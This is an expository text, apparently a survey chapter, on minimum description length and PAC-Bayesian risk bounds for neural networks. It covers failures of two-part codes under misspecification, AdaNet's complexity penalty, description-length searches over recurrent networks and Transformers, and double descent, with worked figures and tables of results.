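The proof takes two lines. By the definition of $q_f$, S is the expected value of

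$$w(z^n)\exp\Big(\eta n\,r^{\mathrm{ann}}(\hat f)-\eta\sum_i r_{\hat f}(z_i)\Big).$$

Dividing by S gives an expression whose expectation is 1, and applying Jensen's inequality completes the proof. Under log loss, when the true density is in the class, the annealed risk with η = 1/α is the divergence $d_\alpha$ of the Barron–Cover theorem, so the factor α plays the same role here as in that theorem.

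For empirical risk minimisation with w = 1, S is the sum, over all possible samples, of the probability that the function trained on each sample assigns to that sample. This is Shtarkov's construction, and COMP is an NML complexity divided by η. For a class of N functions, COMP is at most (log N)/η.

**A posterior with a prior.** Suppose training returns a distribution ρ over functions, from which the user draws one at random, and let π be a distribution fixed before the data arrive. The sum in the theorem then becomes an average over ρ. If we choose $w=e^{-\mathrm{KL}(\rho\Vert\pi)}$, where KL is the relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence), S is at most 1, so COMP is at most KL(ρ‖π)/η. Such bounds are called PAC-Bayesian. If ρ puts all its mass on one function f from a list, the KL term is −log π(f), the length of the first part of a two-part code.

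The KL term is a message length for other posteriors as well. Alice draws f from ρ and sends it with the code based on π, which takes −log π(f) nats. The draw uses −log ρ(f) nats of random bits. Once Bob has decoded the labels, he can compute ρ and recover those bits, so Alice can use them to carry part of another message. The net message length for f is exactly KL(ρ‖π) on average.

This changes how much each of a network's weights adds to the penalty. With a standard normal prior on each weight and a normal posterior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation τ, a weight adds 4.2 nats if τ is 0.01 and 1.9 nats if τ is 0.1. A weight whose posterior equals its prior adds nothing, whereas Barron's grid added about 4.6 nats for every weight at 10,000 examples.

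**Other weightings.** Grünwald and Mehta call $w$ a luckiness function. Each choice of $w$ defines a different code, which is short for samples with large $w$ and longer for the rest. For a penalised criterion the natural choice is $w=e^{-\eta n\,\mathrm{pen}(\hat f)}$, which makes COMP equal to $n\,\mathrm{pen}(\hat f) + (\log S)/\eta$. If $S$ is at most 1, COMP is at most $n\,\mathrm{pen}(\hat f)$.

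### Rademacher complexity and the diameter of the class

For losses between 0 and 1 and η ≤ 1, Grünwald and Mehta also bound the complexity of empirical risk minimisation by

$$\mathrm{COMP}\le6n\,\mathrm{Rad}_n+n\eta D^2,$$

where $\mathrm{Rad}_n$ is the Rademacher complexity of the losses and D is the diameter of the class, the largest root mean square difference between the losses of two functions.

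Both terms come from T, the largest amount by which any function in the class does better on the sample than in expectation, summed over the n examples. Since the annealed risk is at most the excess risk, S is at most the expected value of $e^{\eta T}$. Swapping old and fresh examples, as in Bartlett and Mendelson's proof, shows that T is at most 2n Radₙ on average. A concentration inequality of Talagrand's type then limits how far T exceeds its average. This step at most triples the first term and adds the second.

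As η goes to zero, the diameter term vanishes, the annealed risk becomes the ordinary risk, and the theorem bounds the excess risk by 6 Radₙ. For ReLU networks with V = 1, three weight layers, 1,000 inputs and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.26 for a loss with slope at most 1. A direct argument without codes gives 2 Radₙ, or 0.09. Using S helps only when η can stay large, but then the diameter term remains. With η = 1 and D = 0.5, it adds 0.25 to the bound at every sample size.

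A cover removes it. Divide the class into N balls of radius ε, and split the integral S according to the ball that contains $\hat f$. The logarithm of S is then at most log N plus the logarithm of the largest part. Up to constants, the complexity is at most

$$\frac{\log N(\varepsilon)}{\eta}+n\,\mathrm{Rad}_n(\text{one ball})+n\eta\varepsilon^2.$$

The radius of a ball, which we can choose, replaces the diameter of the class. Mourtada's bound for the Gaussian NML code has the same structure.

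### The learning rate and the Bernstein condition

The theorem bounds the annealed excess risk, but users want the excess risk itself, and the gap between them limits how large η can be. For losses between 0 and 1 and η ≤ 1, the two differ by at most 0.72η times the expected value of $r_f^2$. For example, if a classifier is wrong on 35% of new examples, the best one is wrong on 20%, and their errors are independent, the excess risk is 0.15. The annealed version is 0.10 at η = 0.25, zero at η = 0.77 and negative above that, where the theorem no longer excludes this classifier.

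The Bernstein condition limits the difference. It requires constants B and κ, with κ between 0 and 1, such that every f in the class satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,r_f^2\le B\,(\mathbb E\,r_f)^\kappa.$$

With κ = 1, functions that are nearly as good as f* also have nearly the same loss as f* on almost every example. A constant η of about 0.7/B then keeps the annealed risk above half the excess risk, and the risk bound is of order COMP/n. With κ = 0, the condition adds nothing to the assumption that the loss is bounded. The full 0.72η term then stays in the bound, and the best η shrinks like 1/√n.

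For 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 examples, κ = 0 gives η ≈ 0.03 and an excess risk of at most 0.045. If the best possible classifier is on the list and noise flips 20% of the labels at every input, then κ = 1 and B = 1/0.6, and the bound with η = 0.4 is 0.0033. If noise flips 45% of the labels instead, B rises to 10. Values of κ between 0 and 1 give rates of $n^{-1/(2-\kappa)}$.

For squared loss, κ = 1 holds whenever the class is convex, even if no function in it equals the true regression function. The class of networks with bounded path variation and unlimited width is convex. But a large learning rate η helps little when the class is large. If the metric entropy grows like $\varepsilon^{-p}$ with p below 2, the bound with constant η falls like $n^{-2/(2+p)}$. For path variation with many inputs, p is close to 2, so the rate is close to 1/√n whatever η is. The choice of η matters most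 for classes with few effective parameters.

### A code that nobody can write down

The density $q_f$ contains p, f* and $C_f$, none of which Alice and Bob know. A code with these lengths exists, but no one could build it without knowing the source, even with unlimited computing power. The NML code for deep networks was also impossible to run, but only because of the computation it needed.

The message lengths also differ from the criterion that a user minimises. Sending the sample with the help of f takes

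$$-\log p(z^n)+\eta\sum_i r_f(z_i)-\eta n\,r^{\mathrm{ann}}(f)$$

nats. The last term depends on f, so the function with the smallest penalised training loss need not give the shortest message. The penalty still bounds the risk, because a user can compute the KL term, or estimate the Rademacher complexity, without knowing p. Under a general loss, then, the description length is a tool for the proof, and the exceptions are the cases in which an assumption about the noise makes $q_f$ known.

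### A two-part code that never finds the best classifier

In the interval experiments, the two-part code recovered once the sample was large enough. Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, prove that a two-part code need not recover, however large the sample. Their code encodes a classifier c in log₂(1/P(c)) bits, where P is a prior, and then encodes which of the n labels c gets wrong. This is the standard code if c is assumed to be wrong with the same probability at every input.

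Each input in their example is an infinite sequence of bits x₀, x₁, x₂, …, and the classifier $c_j$ outputs the bit $x_j$. A fair coin decides the label. The bit x₀ disagrees with the label with probability μ, so c₀ has error rate μ. A second coin makes the example hard with probability 2μ′, in which case x₁, x₂, … are independent fair coin tosses. Otherwise the example is easy, and they all equal the label. Every classifier except c₀ therefore has error rate μ′, which we take to be larger than μ. The prior gives $c_k$ a code length of about log₂ k bits, as a good code for whole numbers does.

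With μ = 0.2, μ′ = 0.35 and 10,000 examples, about 7,000 examples are hard. Each bad classifier gets all the hard labels right with probability 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰, so among roughly the first 2⁷⁰⁰⁰, one probably does. Naming it takes about 7,000 bits, plus about 25 for the less efficient part of the code, and there are no errors to list because it fits the sample perfectly. The good classifier c₀ takes a few bits to name, but listing its 2,000 errors takes about 7,220, so the bad classifier gives the shorter message.

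Both lengths grow in proportion to n, so the gap between them widens with more data. The probability of selecting a bad classifier approaches 1, and the error rate stays at 0.35. The same happens for every μ′ below H(μ)/2, where H is the binary entropy in bits. The excess error is largest at μ = 0.2, where it can come arbitrarily close to 0.161. Averaging over all classifiers with Bayes' rule does not solve the problem either. Grünwald and Langford prove that the average can have an error rate of nearly 0.259 when the best classifier's is 0.2.

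The Barron–Cover theorem does not rule this out, because the index of resolvability stays above zero when no candidate is true. The false assumption in the example is mild. Grünwald and Langford also describe a version in which c₀ is never wrong on easy examples and is wrong on two-sevenths of the hard ones. In that version c₀ is the best possible classifier and the only false assumption is that noise is equal at every input, but the code still selects a bad classifier.

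They concede that this learning problem is unlikely to arise in practice. The argument also needs a list with infinite VC dimension. A single network architecture has finite VC dimension, but a list of networks of every size may not. They leave open whether a similar failure can occur for classifiers with real-valued outputs, such as neural networks. On finite lists, however, the failure can appear while the number of examples is below the log of the number of candidates. Barron's grid for a network with 104 units has about exp(5,750) points, which take about 8,300 bits to index, so a list of that size is long enough for the failure to occur with several thousand examples.

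A richer model does not always solve this problem. In another of their examples, three classifiers are each wrong on a third of new examples, and the best of them encodes the labels in 0.918 bits each. An equal mixture of the three needs only 0.792 bits per label, which saves 126 bits on 1,000 labels. But two of the three are wrong together half the time, and despite the mixture's shorter code, the class with the highest probability under it is wrong on half of all examples, no better than a coin toss.

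### Repair by a smaller learning rate

We can fix this by giving the fit less weight relative to the classifier's code length. To do so, we multiply the log-likelihood by η < 1 or, equivalently, the code length by λ = 1/η. In the example with μ = 0.2 and μ′ = 0.35, λ = 2 is enough, because the total for c₀ is still about 0.72 bits per label while the best total for any bad classifier rises to about 0.89.

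No constant λ works for every problem, though. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, derive the exact worst-case error rate in the limit of infinite data. For λ = 1 it is $1-2^{-H(\mu)}$, where μ is the error rate of a classifier with fixed prior probability. For λ > 1 their formula simplifies to the solution q, between μ and ½, of

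$$-(\lambda-1)\log_2\big(q^a+(1-q)^a\big)=H(\mu),\qquad a=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-1}.$$

| Multiplier λ | Learning rate η | Worst-case limit, best classifier at 10% | Worst-case limit, best classifier at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 27.8% | 39.4% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 16.6% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 12.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 11.0% | 21.2% |

λ has to grow with the sample size for the method to reach the best classifier in every case. Zhu and Srebro prove that λ proportional to √n achieves this, with an excess risk of order 1/√n up to logarithms. This choice of λ matches the learning rate for κ = 0 in the Bernstein condition. If λ grows in proportion to n, the method may select the classifier with the shortest description regardless of the data. *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (2026) studies the same question for posteriors with a KL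 penalty.

An older rule also avoids the failure. It minimises the training error rate plus $\sqrt{(\ln(1/P(c))+\ln n)/(2n)}$, and Grünwald and Langford prove that the error rate of the classifier it selects always approaches the best on the list. With 10,000 examples, the classifier that memorised the hard labels scores 0.49, and c₀ scores 0.22 if its prior probability is 0.1.

As with the factor α, the repaired criterion is still the length of a decodable message, and the longer message has the better guarantee. A penalty can therefore be a valid code length and still select a poor predictor. If the noise model is wrong, the penalty must also be large enough for the loss and the data source, which Kraft's inequality does not ensure.

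The right η depends on the data source, so several methods try to learn it from the sample. *Safe Learning* (Grünwald, 2011) tests whether mixing the selected distribution with another candidate compresses the data much better than the selected distribution alone, as the mixture of three classifiers did, and lowers η if so. A later version, the Safe Bayesian, predicts the examples one at a time with a function drawn at random from the posterior and keeps the η with the smallest total loss.

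Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested this method on a regression problem that involves choosing the size of the model. The candidates were polynomials of degree up to 50, with Gaussian noise of constant variance, and the true function was zero. On average, half of the 100 examples had ordinary noise, and the rest lay exactly at (0, 0). These noiseless points violate the assumption of constant variance. Standard Bayesian averaging overfitted badly, and in experiments of this kind its posterior moved to larger models as the sample grew. When the points at (0, 0) were removed, standard Bayesian averaging performed very well. The Safe Bayesian chose η ≈ 0.4 on the full data and also performed very well.

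Grünwald and van Ommen also tried choosing η by Bayesian methods, which favour the value that makes the data most probable and so, in effect, gives the shortest code. The resulting penalty was far too weak. In ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, cross-validation with squared error worked much like the Safe Bayesian, but cross-validation with log loss failed.

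## Two systems that choose a network's structure by a penalty

Most of the experiments described so far chose among intervals, blocks or polynomials, which are easy to fit exactly. Two lines of work use a penalised criterion to choose both the structure and the weights of a neural network. AdaNet adds units to a network as long as the gain in fit exceeds a penalty based on Rademacher complexity. Nur Lan, Roni Katzir and others minimise description length, encoding each network as a string of bits and searching for the shortest total message. We have to ask whether AdaNet's penalty, which comes from a risk bound, is also a code length, and what the description-length criterion, which is a code length by construction, guarantees about risk.

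### The bound behind AdaNet

Cortes, Gonzalvo and colleagues (2016), in *AdaNet*, study classifiers for labels of ±1 with output $f=\sum_j w_jh_j$. Each $h_j$ is a unit in any hidden layer, so the output can draw on shallow and deep units together. The weights into each unit obey a norm limit, and $r_j$ is the Rademacher complexity of all functions that a unit in the same layer as $h_j$ could then compute. Suppose the absolute values of the $w_j$ sum to 1. For any fixed margin ρ > 0, the theorem states that with high probability every such f satisfies

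$$R(f)\le\hat R_\rho(f)+\frac4\rho\sum_j|w_j|\,r_j+\text{remainder},$$

where $\hat R_\rho(f)$ is the share of training examples with $y f(x)\le\rho$. The remainder grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of layers. The complexity term is a weighted average, so a network can contain deep units and keep a good guarantee if it puts little weight on them.

The bound requires a value for $r_j$. If the absolute weights into each unit sum to at most 1 and the inputs lie in [−1, 1], the complexity of layer k is at most $2^k\sqrt{\log(2d)/(2n)}$. For 9,600 examples and 154 inputs, this is 0.035 for the first layer and 0.069 for the second. Barron and Klusowski's bound does not double with each layer, and the extra layer increases it by only about 5%. If the root sum of squares of the weights is limited instead, AdaNet's bound also grows with the square root of the widths below,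 and the value for a second layer on top of a first layer of 1,000 units is 27.

With ρ = ½, 95% confidence and all the weight on the first of two layers, the complexity term is 0.28 and the remainder is 0.13. The bound on the error rate is therefore 41 percentage points above the share of examples inside the margin, so it is better than a coin toss only when that share is below about 9%.

### How AdaNet grows a network

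AdaNet replaces the margin error with a convex loss Φ, such as the exponential or logistic function, and minimises

$$F(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Phi\big(1-y_if(x_i)\big)+\sum_j(\lambda r_j+\beta)\,|w_j|.$$

The weights no longer have to sum to 1. Dividing f by ρ leaves every predicted class unchanged, sets the margin to 1 and makes the weights sum to 1/ρ. The theorem's complexity term then becomes $4\sum_j|w_j|r_j$, which corresponds to λ = 4 and β = 0.

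In each round the algorithm trains two candidate subnetworks with B units per layer, one as deep as the current network and one a layer deeper. Their units can take inputs from units AdaNet added earlier in the layer below. AdaNet keeps the existing network fixed, fits output weights for each candidate, and adds the candidate that gives the lower F. It stops when neither candidate lowers F or after a set number of rounds.

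The penalty sets an entry price for each unit. A single new unit h receives a nonzero output weight only if

$$\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Phi'\big(1-y_if(x_i)\big)\,y_i\,h(x_i)\Big|>\lambda r_h+\beta.$$

The left side measures how well the unit's output matches the labels, with most weight on examples that the current network gets wrong. A deeper unit has a larger r and needs a closer match.

The optimisation problems that Cortes and colleagues emphasise as convex are convex in the output weights once the units are given. Training a candidate's internal weights is as non-convex as ordinary training. One variant avoids this by adding one unit at a time and computing its input weights from a closed formula. The formula also determines the unit's layer, using only the norm limits and the correlations, so the penalty affects only the size of the unit's output weight.

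### What AdaNet chose

Cortes and colleagues tested AdaNet on five pairs of classes from the CIFAR-10 image collection. They reduced each image to 154 numbers describing its colours and edges, and used ten-fold cross-validation with 9,600 training images per fold. The baselines were logistic regression and ordinary networks, whose size they chose by grid search or by 500 trials of Bayesian search.

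| Pair | AdaNet | Logistic regression | Grid search | Bayesian search | Units: AdaNet | Units: grid | Units: Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer, truck | 93.7% | 90.0% | 92.1% | 92.2% | 990 | 2,048 | 1,050 |
| Deer, horse | 84.3% | 76.9% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 1,475 | 2,048 | 488 |
| Car, truck | 84.6% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 2,000 | 2,048 | 1,595 |
| Cat, dog | 69.2% | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 1,800 + 25 | 512 | 155 |
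| Dog, horse | 83.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% | 80.9% | 1,600 | 2,048 | 1,273 |

AdaNet was the most accurate on every pair, by 1.5 to 4 percentage points. It used a second layer only for cats and dogs, the hardest pair. Cortes and colleagues write that AdaNet's networks typically have fewer units than those found by either search. On average, they had fewer units than the grid search's networks on four pairs, but fewer than the Bayesian search's only on deer and trucks.

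On a data set of advertising clicks with 32.7 million training examples, AdaNet reached 78.46% accuracy with one layer of 512 units. The ordinary network that the search selected had four layers of 512 units and reached 78.11%.

These results are weak evidence about the penalty's effect. In the image experiments λ was at most 10⁻⁴, which is 40,000 times smaller than the value in the risk bound, and β was zero. Cortes and colleagues chose λ, B and the norm limit on validation data, so the penalty did not replace hold-out validation. They also left out the term that could have enforced the norm limits while a subnetwork was training, so the trained networks may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. AdaNet adds up subnetworks that it trained one after another, which often improves accuracy even without a penalty.

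The method of estimating $r_j$ also made little difference. One variant replaced the theoretical bound with the standard deviation of the last hidden layer's outputs, so the norm limit no longer needed tuning. It scored 93.1% on deer and trucks, compared with 93.7% for the original, and the standard deviation between folds was about 0.8 points.

Google later turned the method into a general tool that lets users supply their own types of subnetwork (Google Research, *Introducing AdaNet*). *AdaNet* (2019) describes a version that runs on hundreds of machines and is used in production at Google. *Adaptive Explainable Neural Networks (AxNNs)* (2020) uses the same objective to build networks that are easier to interpret.

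### Is AdaNet's penalty a code length?

With the logistic loss, the first term of F is a code length for the labels, because the values of exp(−Φ) for the two possible labels add up to at most 1, as Kraft's inequality requires. The code is inefficient, though, since at f(x) = 0 the values add up to only 0.54 and encoding a label takes 1.31 nats instead of 0.69.

For the penalty, we can reuse the random draw that turned the lasso penalty into a code. For N fixed units with outputs between −1 and 1 and total weight V = Σ|w_j|, a list of k drawn units again takes k log(2N) nats. The logistic loss has curvature at most ¼, so the draw increases the loss by at most nV²/(8k) nats on average. With the best k, the total per example is

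$$V\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N)}{2n}},$$

plus a small amount for sending k and V. If the units are the 154 inputs themselves, this is 0.017V, exactly half of the 0.035 that AdaNet's formula gives for the first layer. For a linear model, which is where AdaNet starts, λ = ½ therefore gives a code length, and the risk bound needs eight times as much.

Hidden units need a longer message, because AdaNet trains them on the labels and Bob has no list to pick them from, so Alice would also have to describe their input weights. The complexity $r_j$ depends on every unit in the layer's class, so a suitable multiple of it may cover the extra length. For squared loss with Gaussian noise, Mourtada's theorem confirms that a multiple of the Gaussian width is enough, but the theorem does not apply to class labels. The largest λ in the image experiments was 5,000 times smaller than ½, so the penalty that Cortes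 and colleagues used was much too small to be a code length even for a linear model.

### Writing a network in bits

Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) minimise the length of the message directly in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time, carries numbers forward from each step to the next, and predicts the next symbol. The length of the second part of the message is the number of bits needed to encode the training strings using these predictions. The strings come from formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. One example is aⁿbⁿ, in which n copies of a precede n copies of b.

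The first part of the message gives the number of units, then each unit's activation function, number of outgoing connections and any added constant. Each connection has a target unit, a weight and one bit that shows whether it acts at once or at the next step. A linear activation takes 0 bits, a square 2 bits, a ReLU, sigmoid or rounding function 4 bits, and a step function 8 bits.

Alice writes each weight as a signed fraction. To send a whole number, she first sends as many ones as the number has binary digits, then a zero, then the digits themselves. The number 5 becomes 1110101, and the weight 2/5 takes 1 bit for the sign, 5 for the numerator and 7 for the denominator, or 13 in total. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) use the same scheme in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* and illustrate it with 0.1 and 0.02234. The weight 0.1 is 1/10 and takes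 13 bits, while 0.02234 is 1117/50,000 and takes 57, even though a penalty on absolute weights would be larger for 0.1.

A decodable code with these lengths exists. The activation lengths alone violate Kraft's inequality, since their sum, 1 + 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/256, is about 1.44, which is more than 1. But the code for whole numbers has a Kraft sum of only 1/4, and every unit contains several such numbers, so the sum over all networks is far below 1.

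The message length changes in jumps as weights change, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. Lan and colleagues instead use a genetic algorithm with 125,000 networks in 250 separate groups, over 25,000 generations. Each step picks two networks at random, discards the one with the longer message, and replaces it with a randomly altered copy of the other. An alteration can add or remove a unit or connection, or change a weight or activation function. The first networks have no hidden units, so a unit survives only if it shortens the total message.

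The search found a network for aⁿbⁿ from 500 training strings. It has a single hidden unit that counts up for each a and down for each b. Lan and colleagues prove that it is correct for every n, which is possible because the network is so small. They give similar proofs for other languages and for a network that learned from 400 examples to add two binary numbers of any size. None of the 84 configurations of standard recurrent networks they trained was perfect on any of these tasks. They chose the best networks of both kinds by test performance. When they chose the description-length networks by training score instead, test performance on one language fell from 100% to 97.6%.

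The search failed on Dyck-2, the language of correctly nested parentheses and brackets, which requires a network to remember all open brackets in order. With 20,000 training strings, the best network it found gave a message of 148,497 bits. The researchers built a correct network by hand that gave a shorter message, 147,804 bits, but the search did not find it.

### Starting from a perfect network

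In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built a perfect LSTM, a standard type of recurrent network, for aⁿbⁿ by hand to separate the effect of the criterion from that of the search. They then trained 3,360 configurations of the same size by gradient descent. The best had a test accuracy of 77.3% and first failed at n = 73.

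A penalty on absolute weights strongly favours the trained network over the hand-built one. The hand-built network's absolute weights sum to about 2,500, against 163 for the trained network, and it contains weights of 127, which the penalty counts 127 times as much as a weight of 1. In the code, a weight of 127 takes 19 bits and a weight of 1 takes 7. The hand-built network takes about 3,900 bits under the code, and the trained network about 5,900. Lan and colleagues conclude that networks miss such solutions because of the usual objectives, not bad luck in training.

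They also moved the hand-built network's weights in random directions and found that the description-length criterion was lowest at the original weights. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their criterion adds the network's length in bits to the average loss per symbol (about 0.36) instead of to the total loss over all strings (about 2,800 bits). The fit therefore hardly affects the criterion, which rises with nearly any random change because simple fractions become long ones.

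Abudy and colleagues correct this by using totals for both parts. They include a perfect network in the initial population and run the genetic algorithm on 500 strings under four criteria: description length, a penalty on absolute weights (L1), a penalty on squared weights (L2), and no penalty. With no penalty, they cap the network's length at three times that of the perfect network. The table gives the length of the selected network in bits and, in brackets, how far its test loss exceeds the theoretical optimum.

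| Language | Perfect start | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 (0.1%) | 460 (0.2%) | 600 (11.4%) | 430 (13.0%) |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 (0.0%) | 366 (0.1%) | 602 (3.2%) | 736 (0.6%) |
| Dyck-1, one kind of bracket | 113 | 113 (0.1%) | 753 (7.5%) | 1,140 (10.7%) | 353 (15.1%) |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 (2.0%) | 1,629 (16.1%) | 2,248 (21.3%) | 1,757 (12.5%) |
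| Nested sums | 967 | 431 (−0.4%) | 1,268 (1.0%) | 1,200 (1.4%) | 3,004 (7.0%) |
| Toy English | 870 | 414 (2.0%) | 1,215 (12.6%) | 1,330 (21.0%) | 2,625 (39.4%) |

When the search minimised description length, it kept the perfect network or found a shorter one with nearly the same loss. Under the other criteria, it replaced the perfect network with larger ones that overfitted the training strings. The ranking was similar when the search could change only the weights, though on the three counting languages every criterion gave results within 1.3% of the optimum. Gradient descent, which cannot use description length, also moved away from the perfect weights on all three languages tested. The drift was small without a penalty and reached 5% with L1 on Dyck-1.

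With 500 Dyck-2 strings, description length favours an imperfect network over one with optimal test loss, although Abudy and colleagues write that it selects perfect solutions over approximations. The selected network and its data take 327 + 2,130 = 2,457 bits, while the network with optimal test loss, found in the weights-only search, takes 490 + 2,122 = 2,612 bits. From the selected network's extra loss per string, we can estimate that the better network would need between 3,000 and 9,000 strings to give the shorter total. The network selected for toy English gave probability zero to a valid continuation, so its true test loss is infinite.

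The comparison also puts L1 at a disadvantage. The networks that L1 selected had absolute weights summing to between 5 and 36, while their training data took 1,500 to 2,500 bits to encode. With a coefficient of 1, the value in the gradient-descent runs, the penalty would be less than 2% of the total. In the LSTM study, the penalty was much larger than the loss, at least 16 against an average of 0.36. Neither study shows how an L1 penalty of the right size would perform.

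### The risk guarantee

The Barron–Cover theorem applies to any two-part code, provided that the network's length is multiplied by some α above 1, but these searches minimise the plain sum of the two lengths. The 2021 encoding is wasteful enough that every network's length could shrink by a tenth without violating Kraft's inequality. Minimising the plain sum is therefore equivalent to using the shorter code with α ≈ 1.1, so the theorem applies.

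The resulting bound is weak. For the 139-bit network and 500 strings, the divergence from the truth is at most 139/500 ≈ 0.28 bits per string. For small errors the divergence at α = 1.1 is only about a tenth of the relative entropy, so the bound allows a loss up to 2.8 bits per string above the optimum of 2.94. Doubling the network's length in the criterion would lower this limit to about 1.1 bits. The selected network's loss was about 0.003 bits above the optimum.

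When a rule determines every answer exactly, a simpler argument works. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that at most 2ᵏ predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer. A predictor with an error rate above ε fits n random examples perfectly with probability at most e^(−εn). So if a k-bit rule is correct, the shortest predictor that fits the data has an error rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ once

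$$n\ge\frac{k\log2+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For k = 139 and ε = δ = 0.05, this takes about 2,000 examples.

Both guarantees concern new data from the same source, but these experiments were designed to test longer strings. In the aⁿbⁿ data, each string stops growing with probability 0.3 at every step, so a string has n ≥ 73 with probability about 5 × 10⁻¹². The LSTM's failures from n = 73 onwards therefore add almost nothing to its risk. The guarantee for longer strings comes from proofs about individual networks, not from a theorem about code length.

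### Larger networks and other ways to encode weights

The description-length networks for counting tasks have 7 to 10 units, and the hand-built network for Dyck-2 has 23. In the 2025 experiments, each genetic search used 252 processor cores for up to two days. To reach larger networks, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) constructs a description length that gradient descent can minimise. The paper applies it to Transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

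Their code sends a distribution over weights instead of exact values, so the penalty is the relative entropy between a posterior and a prior, as in the PAC-Bayesian bounds. Groups of weights share a prior made of several bell curves, which training also adjusts. A weight in a narrow cluster that holds a quarter of the group takes about 2 bits to send. The code therefore favours networks that reuse a few weight values, whatever the size of the network. Shaw and colleagues prove that, for large enough networks, some codes of this type are longer than any other two-part code by at most a constant, for any data set. That constant may be large compared with the message lengths of small networks.

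They also work out which features of a weight code keep it short when a Transformer runs a program stored in its input embeddings. If the code rounds the weights, uses only as many embeddings as the program needs, and shares weights between layers, its length is close to that of the program. Without these features, the length grows in proportion to the number of weights.

Shaw and colleagues tested their criterion on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They compared a network with hand-set weights to networks that started from random weights.

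| Start | Criterion | Network's length | Accuracy on inputs unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set weights | Description length | 870 bits | 100% |
| Random weights | Description length | 2.8 million bits | 60.4% |
| Random weights | Training loss only | – | 56.4% |

All three fitted the training data perfectly. The criterion ranks the correct network first by a factor of about 3,000, but gradient descent does not get close to it. In a simpler test, this probably happened because the prior collapsed into a single broad cluster during training, which removed the reward for repeated values. Dyck-2 had the same difficulty: the correct network had the shorter message, but the genetic algorithm did not find it.

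Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, show that gradient descent can learn exact rules without a description-length penalty. They train small recurrent controllers that read and write symbols on an unlimited grid, minimising an ordinary squared error. A controller trained on additions of numbers with at most 3 digits was correct on every test, with numbers of up to 5,000 digits. Another, with 4,335 parameters, learned from 75 examples to run arbitrary Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The researchers extracted discrete rules from the trained controllers and proved them correct for inputs of any length.

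This result depends on the training data. Each example shows every symbol that an expert program reads and writes and every move it makes, while the formal-language networks are trained only on finished strings. The result shows that a network can miss an exact rule because its data contain too little information about the steps, in which case a better penalty is not the only remedy. It does not refute Abudy and colleagues' claim that L1 and L2 are the wrong objectives for learning from strings alone.

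## Networks with more weights than training examples

In the experiments with description length, the best networks had at most a few dozen units. Networks in everyday use often have many more weights than training examples. Wang and Lin (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Theory for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, give the example of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 60 million weights and 1.2 million training images. The traditional penalty of ½ log n per weight rules out such networks, so their success raises the question of whether a criterion should penalise size at all.

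### Double descent

In 2019 Belkin and others described a pattern called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data falls, rises to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit every training label, and then falls again.

In least squares with n examples and d features, exactly one set of weights fits all the labels when d = n, and those weights usually have to be very large to reproduce the noise. When d > n, many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly. The usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, and adding features allows that sum to shrink.

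Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models*, ran an experiment of this kind with 100 examples. The labels depended on 50 features, whose squared weights summed to 1, and the noise had variance 1. They compared least squares with ridge regression, whose penalty on squared weights has a multiplier λ. We can calculate the average error for this set-up from standard formulas for Gaussian features (for ridge, a large-sample approximation):

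| Features used | Least squares | Ridge with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.90 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 1.41 |
| 90 | 11 | 1.59 |
| 100 | infinite | 1.62 |
| 110 | 12 | 1.64 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.95 |

In the experiment, the error of least squares also peaked near d = 100, while the error of tuned ridge regression followed the traditional U-shape, with its minimum at 50 features. Dwivedi and colleagues conclude that double descent probably results from a poor estimator. The second descent also doesn't justify large models here, because it only brings the error back to 2, the error of predicting zero. A good penalty on the weights removes the peak, but irrelevant features still increase the error.

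### Penalised networks of any width

Hidden units differ from fixed features because training can adapt them to the data. In *Consistency for Large Neural Networks*, Zhan and Xia (2024) first show that some penalty is necessary. Suppose the true function is zero and the noise has variance 1. A network with one hidden layer of at least n + 3 ReLU units, trained without a penalty, fits all the noise, so its expected mean squared error from the true function at the training inputs is exactly 1.

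They then add a penalty on the sum of the absolute output weights of a sigmoid network. The Rademacher complexity of networks with a bounded sum does not depend on the number of units m, as with path variation. Their bound on the error at the training inputs is a constant times

$$\frac{4C^2}{m}+\frac{\log n}{n}\min(m,\sqrt n),$$

where C is a version of Barron's measure of how strongly the target oscillates. The second term stops growing at m = √n, and from there the bound falls with every added unit. Zhan and Xia conclude that there is no need to look for the best size, because larger networks have smaller errors. In their simulations with 1,024 examples and the best penalty at each size, they report the same trend for networks with up to 3,325 units in the first hidden layer.

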